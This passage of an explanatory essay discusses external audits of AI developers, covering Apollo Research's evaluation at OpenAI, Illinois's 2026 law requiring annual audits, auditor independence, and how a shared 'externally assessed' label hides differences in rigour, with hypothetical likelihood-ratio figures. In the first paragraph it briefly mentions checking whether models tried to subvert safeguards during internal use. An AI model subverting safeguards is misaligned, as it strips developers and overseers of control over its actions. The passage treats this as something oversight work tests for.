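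Apollo Research's work at OpenAI partly answers this objection. Apollo will examine four specific claims, including that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. One confirmed attempt would disprove that claim, though finding none wouldn't prove it. Apollo's own *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

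### When the law requires an audit

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators, so a developer with more to hide could choose not to invite any. Illinois will remove that choice for large developers of the most advanced AI. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of them, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

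Once every large developer has an audit, having one will no longer be evidence of care, as with legally required safety frameworks, but the audit's findings still can be. With the detection rates from the earlier example, 95% of careful developers and 50% of careless ones would get a clean report, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Reports of a serious problem would be ten times as common among careless developers as among careful ones. But if developers could choose a lenient auditor that found problems at only 10% of careless companies, the ratio for a clean report would fall to about 1.06.

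Auditors' independence therefore matters even more when the law requires audits, because every developer has to hire an auditor and careless developers will look for the most lenient one. Public disclosure matters too, because when every company is audited, customers who learn only that an audit took place can't tell which companies did well. A regulator that sees the full findings could still act on them.

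### One label for very different checks

The label "externally assessed" could become common well before 2028. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot risk assessments. Early in 2026, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They included Anthropic and Meta, whose overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's index that summer were C+ and D+. Participation therefore didn't distinguish the two companies, however useful the findings were.

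The following hypothetical figures show how much information a shared label can lose.

| Type of assessment | Careful developers | Careless developers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep access, with freedom to publish | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Limited access, with results the developer can restrict | 30% | 65% | 0.46 |
| Either one, described as "externally assessed" | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |

Customers who can tell the stricter assessment from the easier one have strong evidence in favour of developers with the stricter one and some evidence against developers with the easier one, but customers who see only the shared label learn very little. The stricter assessment is still as informative as before, but careful developers get less credit for accepting it, so they may settle for the easier one.

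Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope and level of assurance in a standard format. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Both measures would help regulators and large customers. Others may never open the report, just as few eBay buyers looked beyond a seller's badge. For them, the label itself would have to include the level and date, as in "AAL-2, December 2026".
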